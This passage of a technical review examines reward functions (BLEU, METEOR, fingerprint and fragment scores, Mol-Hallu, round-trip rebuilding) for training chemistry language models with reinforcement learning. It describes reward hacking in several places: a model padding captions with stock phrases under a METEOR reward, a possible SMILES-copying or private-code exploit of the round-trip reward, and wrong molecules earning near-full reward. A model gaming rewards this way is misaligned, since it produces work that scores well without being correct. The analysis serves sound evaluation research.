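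| Format | 0.3824 | 0.2694 | 0.4180 | 0.4974 | 0.3093 | 0.4306 | 0.385 |
| + BLEU-2 | 0.4388 | 0.3163 | 0.4731 | 0.5483 | 0.3593 | 0.4762 | 0.435 |
| + BLEU-4 | 0.4376 | 0.3206 | 0.4747 | 0.5505 | 0.3643 | 0.4798 | 0.438 |
| + METEOR | 0.4378 | 0.3195 | 0.4751 | 0.5458 | 0.3602 | 0.4754 | 0.436 |
| + ROUGE-1 | 0.4380 | 0.3208 | 0.4751 | 0.5520 | 0.3633 | 0.4784 | 0.438 |
| + ROUGE-2 | 0.4370 | 0.3208 | 0.4711 | 0.5531 | 0.3652 | 0.4803 | 0.438 |
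| + ROUGE-L (all six) | 0.4394 | 0.3233 | 0.4767 | 0.5536 | 0.3674 | 0.4827 | 0.441 |
| All six, without warm-up | 0.1333 | 0.0579 | 0.2371 | 0.2784 | 0.1027 | 0.2081 | 0.170 |

Almost all of the improvement came from BLEU-2, which accounts for 91% of the full reward's gain in the mean score. Adding it to the format reward raised the BLEU-2 score from 0.3824 to 0.4388, and the full reward reached only 0.4394. It also raised the five scores that were not yet in the reward. Adding METEOR raised the METEOR score by 0.0004. No score in the later rows is more than 0.009 above its value in the BLEU-2 row, although Zhao and colleagues describe a clear synergy between the rewards. They don't report how much the three runs varied, so these differences could be due to chance.

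The warm-up mattered far more than the choice of reward. It raised BLEU-2 from 0.084 to 0.383, and reinforcement learning added another 0.057. The warm-up took about one GPU hour and reinforcement learning about 1,200.

### What averaging prevents

Zhao and colleagues also trained with single scores as the reward. When METEOR was the only reward, the METEOR score rose but BLEU and ROUGE fell considerably, which they call reward hacking. A METEOR reward had a similar effect on photo captions and spoken answers. METEOR's emphasis on recall is a likely cause, because it rewards extra stock phrases.

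Suppose a caption and its reference both have 30 words, and 18 of them match. The model then appends ten words of stock phrasing, three of which match. METEOR's weighted mean of precision and recall rises from 0.60 to 0.68. ROUGE-1 stays at 0.60, and the single-word precision that BLEU uses falls from 0.60 to 0.53. The average of the three stays at about 0.60, so using it as the reward gives the model almost no incentive to add the words.

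Averaging helps here because the scores disagree about whether the longer caption is better. It can't correct an error that all the scores share. If each score's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of six has variance

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{6}$$

If six equally noisy scores have independent errors, the error variance of their average is 0.17 times that of a single score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 0.92, so averaging removes almost none of the error. All six scores in MolReasoner's reward count matching words, and none gives extra weight to the words that identify the compound. In the lactate example, all six are higher for the wrong answer than for the correct paraphrase, with averages of 0.80 and 0.21.

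However, stock phrases may make an overlap reward more useful in GRPO than this comparison suggests. After the warm-up, all eight captions in a group probably follow the same template. The words they share then raise every score equally and cancel out of the advantages, so the differences between captions come from the chemical names. Zhao and colleagues print a 28-word reference in which only the name of the dipeptide Met-Ala, which occurs twice, identifies the compound. A caption with another dipeptide's name in both places still gets a BLEU-2 of 0.91. But if one caption in a group of eight has the right name and seven have wrong ones, GRPO gives the correct caption an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, the same as it would with an exact-match reward.

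This works only if the model samples the right name. If all eight names are wrong, the advantages depend on how many words each name shares with the right one and which stock phrases match the reference. For Met-Ala, MolReasoner gave the correct name but added "major species at pH 7.3", which isn't in the reference caption. In a group with no correct names, a phrase like that could decide which caption training reinforces. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a group contains a correct caption.

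### BLEU-4 as the reward in Chem-R

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine chemistry tasks at once, measuring success on captions by BLEU-4. They had first trained the model with SFT, initially on chemistry questions with plain answers and then on written-out reasoning. They also trained versions that skipped some of these stages. The last column shows how often each version converted a systematic chemical name into exactly the right SMILES string.

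| Training | Caption BLEU-4 | Correct name conversions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GRPO only | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| SFT on plain answers | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| SFT on plain answers, then GRPO | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| SFT on plain answers, then on reasoning | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Both kinds of SFT, then GRPO | 0.41 | 0.49 |

GRPO raised the reasoning model's BLEU-4 from 0.33 to 0.41, but the model had scored 0.40 before it learned to write out its reasoning, so GRPO mostly recovered what the model had lost in that stage. Without the reasoning stage, GRPO added only 0.01. In translation and instruction following, too, SFT on the references matched or beat a BLEU reward in most comparisons.

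The version trained with GRPO alone scored 0.17 for its captions, compared with 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet it converted almost none of the names correctly, while Gemini converted 17%. Converting names is a different task from captioning, but a model that understood molecules well enough to describe them should manage at least some conversions. The GRPO-only model had probably learned how ChEBI-20 captions are worded but little about the molecules.

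### MolReasoner's own checks on correctness

Besides using overlap scores, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the responses of several models for clear logic, factual correctness, conciseness, format and outcome, giving it expert ratings as examples. In their published prompt, they told GPT-5 that experts tend to be more generous than it is and that it should "not hesitate to assign 4s and 5s" to good responses. Experts then rated 30 of the responses again. Their scores differed from GPT-5's by 0.38 on average on the five-point scale, slightly less than the variation of 0.45 between experts.

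That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ratings bunched near the top of a scale can't differ by much. If experts gave 62% of the responses a 4 and the rest a 5, a judge that always gave a 4 would also be off by 0.38 on average. Thirty responses are also too few to show whether GPT-5 detects a wrong chemical name in an otherwise good caption.

For the second check, an error analysis, the team sampled 150 captions with their reasoning from each model, removed those in which both were clearly correct, and drew 100 of the rest to study more closely. At least 100 of MolReasoner's 150 responses must therefore have had a wrong caption, flawed reasoning or both. GPT-5 did most of the labelling, and people spot-checked it.

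To count as correct, a caption had to have the right chemical class, the right main functional groups (the groups of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts) and, where the reference specified it, the right acid or base form, so calling lactate a conjugate acid was an error. Compared with general-purpose models, a larger share of MolReasoner's errors had sound reasoning but a wrong caption, and a smaller share had invented structures. Zhao and colleagues argue that errors like MolReasoner's are easier to diagnose. But these shares don't show which model made fewer errors overall.

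Both checks compare MolReasoner with other models, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how correctness changed between the warm-up and the end of reinforcement learning. Applying their criteria to captions from before and after GRPO would show whether the captions became more correct as BLEU-2 rose by 0.057.

### Scoring the chemical terms

An automatic measure of correctness has to give more weight to chemical terms than to other words. In *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) introduced Mol-Hallu, a measure of this kind for answers to questions about molecules. They used a Llama model to collect chemical terms from two large databases, then filtered the list and had people check it, which left 97,219 terms. About half describe structure, and the rest describe properties, uses or natural sources.

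Mol-Hallu computes precision separately for chemical terms ($P_e$) and for all other words ($P_\varnothing$). A chemical term gets full credit if it occurs in the reference answer. It can also get credit for occurring in a longer description of the molecule, since it may then be true even though the reference answer doesn't mention it. The score combines the two precisions and then brings in recall $R$, which measures how much of the reference's wording the answer contains:

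$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{N_{wrong}}{N_{total}}},\qquad P=\gamma P_\varnothing+(1-\gamma)P_e,\qquad \text{Mol-Hallu}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $N_{wrong}$ and $N_{total}$ are the number of wrong chemical terms and of all chemical terms in the answer. Because of the square root, even a few errors shift much of the weight to the chemical terms. If one term in four is wrong, $\gamma$ is 0.5. If $P_e$ is 0.75 and all other words match, $P$ is 0.88. If every term is wrong, both $\gamma$ and $P_e$ fall to zero, and the whole score does too.

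Li and colleagues tested 20 models and found three or four false terms per answer on average. Some models with similar overlap scores had very different Mol-Hallu scores.

| Model | BLEU-2 | METEOR | Mol-Hallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolT5-small | 49.5 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| MolT5-base | 50.2 | 56.0 | 44.7 |
| MolT5-large | 49.6 | 55.8 | 60.1 |
| BioMedGPT | 37.3 | 48.3 | 43.9 |
| 3D-MoLM | 32.0 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
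| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.3 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

MolT5-base has the highest BLEU-2 of the three MolT5 models but is about 15 points behind the other two on Mol-Hallu. Li and colleagues don't explain why the middle-sized model does so much worse. Their tests also suggest that models can answer many of the questions without using the molecule's structure. Removing the SMILES string from the input lowered accuracy by about 5%, while hiding or changing the drug's name in the question lowered it by about 21%.

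Their examples of overlap scores failing are less convincing. One reference reads "This compound is isolated from the plants Sorbus cuspidata and Calceolaria dentata." For the nonsensical answer "Hexaen is isolated from the plants pentahydroxy and benzoate", they report a BLEU of 79%, a ROUGE of 86% and a Mol-Hallu of 43%. But counting whole words gives a BLEU-2 of only 41% and a ROUGE-1 of 57%. In another example, an answer with all four key terms wrong has a Mol-Hallu of 66%, higher than the average of any model they tested.

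Mol-Hallu takes little enough compute to use as a reward, but a model could exploit its formula. If no chemical term is wrong, $\gamma$ is 1 and precision depends entirely on the other words. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by naming one safe term and filling the rest of the answer with stock phrases. Only recall would discourage this, but recall still measures overlap with the reference, so it would also penalise a correct paraphrase.

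Li and colleagues trained their model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rather than using Mol-Hallu as a reward. DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward. In each pair, the preferred answer was the reference, and the rejected one was either a sample from the model or the reference with some chemical terms replaced by wrong ones. When two answers differ only in their chemical terms, most of the training signal comes from those terms, whereas an overlap score would rate the two answers almost equally.

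This, together with SFT on questions that hid the drug names, raised MolT5's Mol-Hallu from 46.2 to 49.0 and its BLEU-2 from 34.5 to 40.7. Llama's Mol-Hallu rose from 44.2 to 46.3 and its BLEU-2 from 33.2 to 38.8. Although the training targeted false terms, it improved BLEU-2 more than Mol-Hallu. The results don't separate the effects of DPO and SFT. Park and colleagues have since introduced another hallucination score for molecule descriptions and a GPT-based judge of caption quality, but used both for evaluation.

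### Comparing separate facts

Terms can all be correct and still be combined into a false statement. Gkoumas and Liakata (2024), in *Less for More*, therefore compare captions fact by fact. A Llama model splits the reference and the generated caption into statements that each contain one piece of information. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, then compares every statement in one text with every statement in the other. This gives two scores:

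$$\text{Hallucination}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\min_i C_{j,i},\qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j E_{i,j}$$

where the caption has $L$ statements and the reference has $N$. $C_{j,i}$ is the probability that statement $j$ in the caption contradicts statement $i$ in the reference, and $E_{i,j}$ is the probability that statement $j$ supports statement $i$.

Coverage is a recall score that compares meanings instead of words, so it could credit a correct paraphrase. The hallucination score has a serious weakness. It takes the minimum across the statements in the reference, so a false statement counts fully only if it contradicts all of them. One unrelated reference statement is enough to bring the false statement's score close to zero.

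This happens in one of Gkoumas and Liakata's examples. The reference describes an antimicrobial molecule of the antifungal class, and the generated caption describes an antiviral that treats hepatitis C, but the hallucination score is only 0.02. Another wrong caption, whose reference contains a single statement, scores 0.75. They found low hallucination in all the models they compared and suggest that the narrow range of topics kept the captions factual. However, the formula could produce the same low scores even if the captions were full of errors.

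Coverage differed more between models. Their best models covered 69% of the reference's content, against 51% for Meditron, which was trained on ten times as much data from the same set. They report that their method separates the two sets of captions more clearly than comparing whole texts or sentences does. But they assumed their own model's captions were better instead of asking chemists, so this is not evidence that the scores track correctness. They also warn that the model that compares statements may be unreliable on technical language.

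*ALMol* (2024) checks facts in a related way, using questions about the noun phrases in a generated caption, much like the question-answering scores that Scialom and colleagues used for summaries. Neither paper uses its check as a reward. A reward based on coverage alone would encourage captions that list every plausible property, and the hallucination score would do little to discourage this.

### Rebuilding the molecule from its caption

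If a caption describes a molecule accurately and completely, a reader should be able to draw the molecule from it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RTMol*, turned this idea into a reward. One language model plays two roles, first describing a molecule $x$ and then trying to rebuild it from the description alone. If the result is $x'$, the reward is

$$S(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x' \text{ is not a valid molecule}\\ T_1+T_2+T_3+\mathbb{1}[x=x'] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

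Each $T$ is a fingerprint similarity, which measures from 0 to 1 how much two molecules' lists of structural features overlap. The last term adds 1 if the molecules are identical, so the maximum is 4. The reward does not compare the caption with a reference caption, so it doesn't penalize a correct paraphrase for its wording. A caption with "conjugate acid" in place of "conjugate base" should lead to the wrong molecule and lose at least the 1 point for an exact match.

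The team used GRPO to train ChemDFM, a chemistry model with eight billion parameters. They alternated between training it to write captions and training it to build molecules from the reference captions. They tested it on 100 molecules from ChEBI-20, so one percentage point in the table is one molecule. Morgan similarity is one of the three fingerprint similarities.

| Training | Rebuilt exactly | Valid molecules | Morgan similarity |
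|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 90% | 0.457 |
| Captioning and building trained separately | 30% | 94% | 0.571 |
| Round trip, BLEU and METEOR reward | 26% | 96% | 0.583 |
| Round trip, fingerprint reward | 28% | 98% | 0.597 |

Training with the fingerprint reward raised exact matches from 19 to 28. Training the two tasks separately produced slightly more exact matches, but the round trip scored slightly higher on validity and similarity. Replacing the fingerprint similarities with BLEU and METEOR reduced exact matches by two, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 100 molecules.

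The paper's BLEU scores seem to measure overlap between strings that represent molecules, so this may not be a test of overlap between captions. The evidence is that the reference captions themselves score only 0.15 on another dataset.

Better captions may also explain only part of the rise from 19 to 28. The same training made the model much better at building molecules, with exact matches rising from 24 to 54 when it worked from the reference captions. It would therefore have recovered more molecules even if its own captions had not changed. The gap between 54 with the reference captions and 28 with its own suggests that its captions still omitted or misstated a good deal of structure. A fairer test would have one fixed model, or a chemist, rebuild molecules from captions written before and after training.

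The round-trip reward has a clear advantage where the references are poor. In L+M-24, a dataset whose captions were assembled from database entries, many list uses and effects without describing the structure. From these references, the trained model rebuilt fewer than 0.1% of the molecules exactly, with an average Morgan similarity of 0.14. From its own captions, it rebuilt 2.7% exactly, with an average similarity of 0.62. Training on overlap with such references would have taught it to leave out the structure. On a third dataset, however, the model rebuilt more molecules exactly from the references (4.3%) than from its own captions (2.6%).

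The reward doesn't require a readable description. A caption that repeated the SMILES string would let the model rebuild the molecule perfectly. Chen and colleagues train the molecule-building role only on reference captions and keep it fixed while they train the captioning role. This makes it harder for training to produce a private code between the two roles, but it doesn't rule out copying. The reward also covers only what helps to identify the structure, so a false statement about a drug's use or the plant it comes from doesn't lower the reward if the rebuilt molecule is still right.

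## Rewards built from fingerprints and fragments for generating molecules

Generating a molecule reverses the captioning task, so the model reads a description and writes a SMILES or SELFIES string. Researchers use the same ChEBI-20 pairs for both tasks. Here a program can check the answer by converting the string into a structure and comparing it with the reference. But general-purpose models rarely get the whole structure right, so an exact-match reward is often zero for every answer in a group. In MolReasoner, Zhao and colleagues therefore rewarded partial resemblance, mostly with scores that compare structures instead of strings. Those scores rose during training, but the number of exactly correct molecules barely changed.

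### One molecule, many strings

SMILES uses letters for atoms, parentheses for branches and an equals sign for a double bond. Lactic acid is `CC(O)C(=O)O`. Writing it from the other end gives `OC(=O)C(C)O`, which is the same molecule. Changing the last letter of the first string to N gives `CC(O)C(=O)N`, which is lactamide, a different compound. The table compares the second and third strings with the first, treating each character as a word and counting runs of up to four characters.

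| Answer | Compound | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `OC(=O)C(C)O` | Lactic acid | 0.62 |
| `CC(O)C(=O)N` | Lactamide | 0.89 |

Software can remove part of the problem by converting every string to a canonical form, so that each molecule has only one string. *MolGVR* (2026) describes an evaluation that does this before computing BLEU. The correct answer then scores 1, but lactamide, an incorrect answer whose canonical form is `CC(O)C(N)=O`, still scores 0.65.

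BLEU is also a poor guide to which model is better. *3D-MolT5* (2024) gives these results on ChEBI-20, including the figures for MolT5-large from *Translation between Molecules and Natural Language* (2022).

| Model | String BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| MolT5-base | 0.769 | 8.1% |
| MoMu-base | 0.815 | 18.3% |
| MolT5-large | 0.854 | 31.1% |
| 3D-MolT5 | 0.849 | 48.7% |

3D-MolT5 gets more than one and a half times as many molecules right as MolT5-large, but its BLEU is slightly lower. *IMG2SMI* (2021) similarly reports that, in reading molecules from images, BLEU hardly differed between systems whose other scores varied widely. Randomly chosen molecules had a BLEU-1 of 0.053, against 0.051 for OSRA, an image-reading program. *Interactive Molecular Discovery with Natural Language* (2023) likewise rejects textual similarity as evidence that a generated molecule is accurate.

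### Fingerprints and Tanimoto similarity

A molecular fingerprint is a row of bits that records which structural features a molecule has. A program computes it from the structure, so `CC(O)C(=O)O` and `OC(=O)C(C)O` have the same fingerprint. To compare two molecules, chemists usually take the Tanimoto similarity of their fingerprints:

$$T=\frac{c}{a+b-c}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of features in each molecule and $c$ is the number they share. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

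MolReasoner uses three kinds of fingerprint. *From What to Why* (2025) gives typical definitions:

| Fingerprint | Features |
|---|---|
| MACCS | 166 fixed patterns, such as a hydroxyl group or an aromatic ring |
| RDKit | Every chain of one to seven connected atoms |
| Morgan | Every atom with its surroundings, up to two bonds away |

Morgan fingerprints with this radius are also called ECFP4. RDKit and Morgan fingerprints typically have 1,024 or 2,048 bits, far fewer than the number of possible features. A hash function assigns each feature to a bit, so different features sometimes share a bit.

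The three fingerprints have different baselines. In the *IMG2SMI* results, random molecules had an average similarity to the reference of 0.34 with MACCS, 0.22 with RDKit and 0.11 with Morgan. A MACCS similarity of 0.34 may therefore be no better than chance, while a Morgan similarity of 0.34 indicates a good deal of shared structure. These differences don't distort GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, but they matter when interpreting the results.

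### MolReasoner's structural reward

Zhao and colleagues started with SFT on about 24,000 examples in which GPT-4o explained how to get from a description to its molecule, much as they had done for captions. They then ran GRPO with the same formula as for captions, $0.5+1.5\,S$ for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise, but with a structural score as $S$:

$$S=\frac{\text{FP}+\text{SELFIES}+\text{FRAG}+\text{FG}}{4}$$

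Each of the four terms in $S$ runs from 0 to 1. FP is the mean of the three fingerprint similarities,

$$\text{FP}=\frac{T_{Morgan}+T_{MACCS}+T_{RDKit}}{3}$$

and covers the structure as a whole. An answer with the wrong ring system or the wrong arrangement of atoms should lose points here.

The SELFIES term is the BLEU score between the two SELFIES strings, computed character by character. It is the only term that compares strings, and it should penalise answers that are much too long or too short, but it is a weak test of order. Every SELFIES symbol is in square brackets, so most atoms take up three characters, as in `[C]` or `[O]`, and a run of four characters spans at most two neighbouring symbols. Shuffling the symbols in a string leaves all individual characters and adjacent pairs matched, because every junction between symbols is the same pair, `][`.

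The other two terms address what the team calls hallucinations, where the model writes a valid molecule with pieces that don't belong in it. A program called EFGs splits each molecule into functional groups and hydrocarbon pieces. If $F$ is the set of pieces in the answer and $F^*$ the set in the reference,

$$\text{FRAG}=\frac12\cdot\frac{|F\cap F^*|}{|F\cup F^*|}+\frac12\cdot\frac{|F\cap F^*|}{|F^*|}$$

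The first half is the Jaccard similarity (the same formula as Tanimoto), which falls if the answer has extra pieces or lacks some. The second half is recall, which falls only if pieces are missing. Recall increases the incentive to guess, as it does in METEOR. If the reference and the answer have five pieces each and share four, adding a sixth piece to the answer raises the expected Jaccard score when that piece has more than a 36% chance of being the missing one. With the combined formula, the threshold drops to 21%.

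FG compares how many functional groups of each type the two molecules have:

$$\text{FG}=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_k|n_k-n_k^*|}{\sum_k n_k^*+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of groups of type $k$ in the answer and $n_k^*$ the number in the reference. Groups that contain only carbon and hydrogen don't count, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the reference has three functional groups, leaving one out gives a score of 0.72. Replacing one with a different type gives 0.51, because the missing group and the extra group both count. This term limits the guessing that recall encourages, as long as the guessed piece is a functional group.

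An answer with no functional groups still scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, whenever the reference has some. In MolReasoner's results, GPT-4o averages 0.37 on this measure although only 32% of its answers are valid molecules, so its score may reflect little more than the formula's minimum.

### Four more molecules out of 3,300

Zhao and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time, as they had for captions, and again averaged three runs.

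| Reward | Exact match | String BLEU | Morgan | MACCS | RDKit | Fragment Jaccard | Fragment recall | Functional groups | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | 0.0653 | 0.744 | 0.351 | 0.663 | 0.422 | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.518 | 0.926 |
| Format | 0.0734 | 0.755 | 0.349 | 0.659 | 0.419 | 0.488 | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.955 |
| + Fingerprints | 0.0735 | 0.764 | 0.356 | 0.662 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.617 | 0.518 | 0.961 |
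| + Fragments | 0.0741 | 0.764 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.429 | 0.515 | 0.635 | 0.534 | 0.961 |
| + Functional groups | 0.0743 | 0.768 | 0.360 | 0.675 | 0.435 | 0.517 | 0.637 | 0.539 | 0.963 |
| + SELFIES BLEU (full reward) | 0.0746 | 0.783 | 0.362 | 0.676 | 0.437 | 0.522 | 0.642 | 0.539 | 0.966 |
| Full reward, without warm-up | 0.0036 | 0.148 | 0.098 | 0.340 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.318 | 0.729 |

On the ChEBI-20 test set of about 3,300 molecules, exact matches rose from about 215 after the warm-up to 246 with the full reward. Of those 31 additional matches, 27 came from the format reward, which only checks that the answer is inside answer tags. The four chemical terms together added the other four, including one from the last term, SELFIES BLEU. The sampling error in each exact-match figure is about 15 molecules, so a gain of four can't be distinguished from no gain.

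It is less clear why the format reward helped. Every SELFIES string decodes to a valid molecule in principle, but a model can still invent symbols or fail to give an answer. Format training raised the number of valid answers by about 97. If these additional answers were correct as often as the rest, they would add only about seven exact matches. The other 20 new matches may be due to chance, or to the kind of sharpening that Choshen and colleagues found when they trained a translation model on a constant reward.

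The similarity scores rose by more. From the format reward to the full reward, fragment Jaccard rose by 0.034, fragment recall by 0.027, and the fingerprint similarities by 0.013 to 0.018. Adding the fragment term mostly raised the fragment and functional-group scores, and adding SELFIES BLEU mostly raised string BLEU. All nine scores in the table except exact match and validity are also terms in the reward. The team also reports edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the reference. It isn't in the reward, and it fell only from 27.2 to 26.0 over the same comparison.

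The evidence supports the claim that structural feedback made the wrong molecules resemble the right ones slightly more. This is narrower than Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback substantially improved chemical accuracy beyond what the format reward achieved. The closer resemblance could help a chemist who wants a starting point for a search, but it is little help to someone who needs the compound in the description, since more than nine answers in ten were still wrong.

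The choice of reward may not fully explain the weak result. The learning rate in GRPO was a hundredth of the rate in the warm-up, and the similarity gains were also small, so the training may have changed the model very little. The table also has no run with exact match as the reward, which would have shown whether any reward could do better under the same conditions.

As in captioning, the warm-up mattered most. Without it, the model trained on the full reward got about 12 molecules right. Its MACCS similarity of 0.34 and Morgan similarity of 0.10 are about what random molecules score in *IMG2SMI*. The two papers use different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to have learned very little from the reward about following the description.

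### Comparing MolReasoner with other models

BLEU and exact match disagree most in MolReasoner's comparison with other models. One of these is a Llama 3 model that the team fine-tuned with MSR, an earlier method that has the model work through structural information before answering.

| Model | String BLEU | Exact match | Exact matches in 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with MSR, fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.107 | 354 |
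| MolReasoner | 0.78 | 0.075 | 246 |

MolReasoner's BLEU score is more than twice the fine-tuned model's, but the fine-tuned model is clearly better on the measure closest to the task, getting 108 more molecules right.

Pooling BLEU over a whole test set can produce this pattern. If a model gives a perfect string for half of the descriptions and nothing for the other half, its output is half as long as the references. The brevity penalty alone then lowers BLEU to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, while exact match is 0.5. Very long faulty strings can also lower pooled BLEU by adding unmatched n-grams. Either could have happened to the Llama model.

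The fingerprint similarity averages in at least one of the team's tables must leave out invalid answers, although the team says it scores every generated molecule, including invalid ones. In that table, only 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers are valid, yet its average RDKit similarity is 0.37. If invalid answers counted as zero, the average could not exceed 0.012. Leaving them out hardly affects MolReasoner, which rarely produces invalid molecules, but it makes some of the models it is compared with look much better than they are.

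Earlier specialised models did far better on exact matches. MolT5-large, which has about a tenth of MolReasoner's parameters, got 31% of the ChEBI-20 test molecules right in 2022 without reinforcement learning. Unlike those models, MolReasoner writes out its reasoning, but the reward depends only on the format and the final molecule, so it does nothing to make the reasoning accurate. In one printed example, the prompt contains only a description of a phospholipid, but MolReasoner's reasoning refers to "the provided fragments" and proposes to use them. The warm-up prompts had included a list of fragments, and the model apparently learned to mention one whether or not it was there. Its final molecule was correct and would have earned the full reward.

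### Wrong molecules with almost full marks

FRAG uses sets, so it ignores how often a piece occurs. FG counts occurrences but skips groups made only of carbon and hydrogen. Neither term can therefore detect the length of a plain carbon chain.

Zhao and colleagues' example prompts show how this happens. In the fragment list for a small ring compound, each plain carbon atom is coded separately, and the code C020 occurs twice, once for each CH₂ group. In a long chain, the same code would occur a dozen times or more, but a set would keep only one copy. Octadecanoic (stearic) acid, with 18 carbons, and hexadecanoic (palmitic) acid, with 16, then have identical fragment sets and one acid group each, so both terms are 1.

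The fingerprints don't distinguish the two acids, because both chains are longer than any pattern the fingerprints record. Only the SELFIES term differs. The acids' SELFIES strings have 74 and 68 characters, so the shorter one gets a brevity penalty of 0.92.

The next table gives the full calculation for this error and two others. The calculations use the usual default, in which neither the fingerprints nor the fragments record stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space).

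| Reference | Wrong answer | FP | SELFIES | FRAG | FG | Mean $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octadecanoic acid | Hexadecanoic acid | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| L-alanine | D-alanine (its mirror image) | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Thiophene-2-carbaldehyde | Thiophene-3-carbaldehyde | Below 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | Between 0.75 and 1 |

The last pair are positional isomers, which have the same pieces attached at different places. Thiophene is a ring of four carbons and one sulphur, and the aldehyde group can attach next to the sulphur or one place further away. The team also printed this compound as an example. Its fragment list contains only the ring and the aldehyde group, so the list fits both isomers.

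The SELFIES term can score this wrong isomer above the correct one. If the model writes the correct molecule starting from the sulphur, and the program doesn't first convert the strings to a standard order, BLEU is 0.89. The wrong isomer gets 0.99 when written in the same order as the reference. The fingerprints should outweigh that difference, since the correct molecule scores 1 on them however the model writes it.

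A near-perfect score for a wrong answer can mislead GRPO when other reward differences in the group are larger. If a group contains one octadecanoic acid and the rest are hexadecanoic acid, the wrong answer gets the same advantage as it would with an exact-match reward, as with the dipeptide captions. But if a group of three contains both acids and one answer in the wrong format, the rewards are 2.00, 1.97 and 0, and the advantages are +0.72, +0.69 and −1.41, so training reinforces the wrong acid almost as strongly as the right one.

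Chain length matters in this dataset because it contains many lipids. In its error analysis, the team's example of a logical inconsistency is a model that claims an 18-carbon chain but assembles a 16-carbon one. Counting repeated fragments would help, since the 18-carbon and 16-carbon acids would then have 18 and 16 pieces and a Jaccard similarity of 0.89 instead of 1. Positional isomers would still score 1.

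The team notes that the reward also does not measure whether a chemist could make the molecule or whether its shape is physically feasible.

### How often fingerprints fail

Different molecules can have the same fingerprint. Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026), in *On the limitations of molecular representations*, computed fingerprints for 10.3 billion molecules in a commercial catalogue. Without stereochemistry, 13.2% of the molecules shared their Morgan fingerprint with at least one other, and including it reduced this to 2.2%, or about 225 million molecules. Molecules with the same fingerprint commonly differed in the length of a carbon chain, the size of a ring, the number of times a part was repeated or the position of a substituent.

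In the team's analysis of these causes, some pairs of molecules were identical under all three fingerprint types, so combining fingerprints doesn't guarantee that a reward will distinguish two molecules. MolReasoner's reward uses only one of those types, Morgan, but MACCS and RDKit fingerprints also record small patterns without counting how often most of them occur.

These differences can affect laboratory results. Blake and colleagues found about 40,000 groups of molecules that had identical Morgan fingerprints and had been tested in the same biological assay. In about half of the groups, the most and least active molecules differed in activity at least twofold, and in more than 5,000 they differed more than tenfold. In one case, changing the length of a linking chain changed potency 180-fold.

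Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, give examples of the chain-length problem. Tetradecanoic acid and pentacosanoic acid have 14 and 25 carbons, but their Morgan similarity is exactly 1. Tetraethylene glycol and octaethylene glycol, which consist of four and eight copies of the same unit, also have a similarity of exactly 1. Among 603 million pairs of molecules, the team found 2,853 that had a similarity of at least 0.999 but were at least ten bond changes apart. Of these, 43.5% differed by a whole number of CH₂ units.

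That is a tiny fraction of all pairs, but a model's answers aren't random molecules. After the warm-up, many of them nearly match the reference, and in those an extra CH₂ or a displaced group is likely to be the only error.

Fingerprints can also understate how similar two molecules are. Blake and colleagues compared Tanimoto similarity with a slower measure that counts how many bonds must be removed before two molecules have the same structure. For Morgan fingerprints, the rank correlation was −0.63, where −1 would be perfect agreement. One pair of closely related molecules had a Tanimoto similarity of only 0.276. *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (2025) adds that tautomers, readily interconverting forms of one compound that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom, can have different fingerprints. A model could therefore lose reward for generating the right compound as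 a different tautomer.

Fingerprint rewards are particularly weak on stereochemistry, which many ChEBI-20 descriptions specify, for instance by naming L-leucine rather than leucine. Orsi and Reymond (2024), in *One chiral fingerprint to find them all*, note that common fingerprints generally leave it out. They also tested versions that include it, generating every stereoisomer of several natural products and counting the different fingerprints. Morgan fingerprints with a radius of two bonds distinguished all 32 stereoisomers of glucose, but produced only 36 different fingerprints for the 2,048 stereoisomers of a peptide of 11 amino acids, all lysine or leucine. When Orsi and Reymond shuffled the order of the amino acids instead, 330 different peptides produced only four different fingerprints.

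Their own fingerprint, MAP4C, distinguished all of these molecules. It records pairs of local surroundings and the number of bonds between them, so it retains distance information that Morgan fingerprints lose. Its similarity also falls in proportion to the number of wrong stereocentres, which makes it suitable for a graded reward. Replacing the Morgan term with MAP4C should remove some of the blind spots, though nobody has reported training a language model that way.

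MolReasoner's error analysis also counted a molecule as correct if its atoms were connected in the right way, even when the stereochemistry was wrong.

### Partial credit when several molecules fit

Better fingerprints would not change what a similarity reward encourages when the model is unsure which molecule the description refers to. Some descriptions are ambiguous. For example, one in ChEBI-20 reads "The molecule is a dipeptide formed from L-leucine and L-methionine residues", which fits two compounds because either amino acid can come first.

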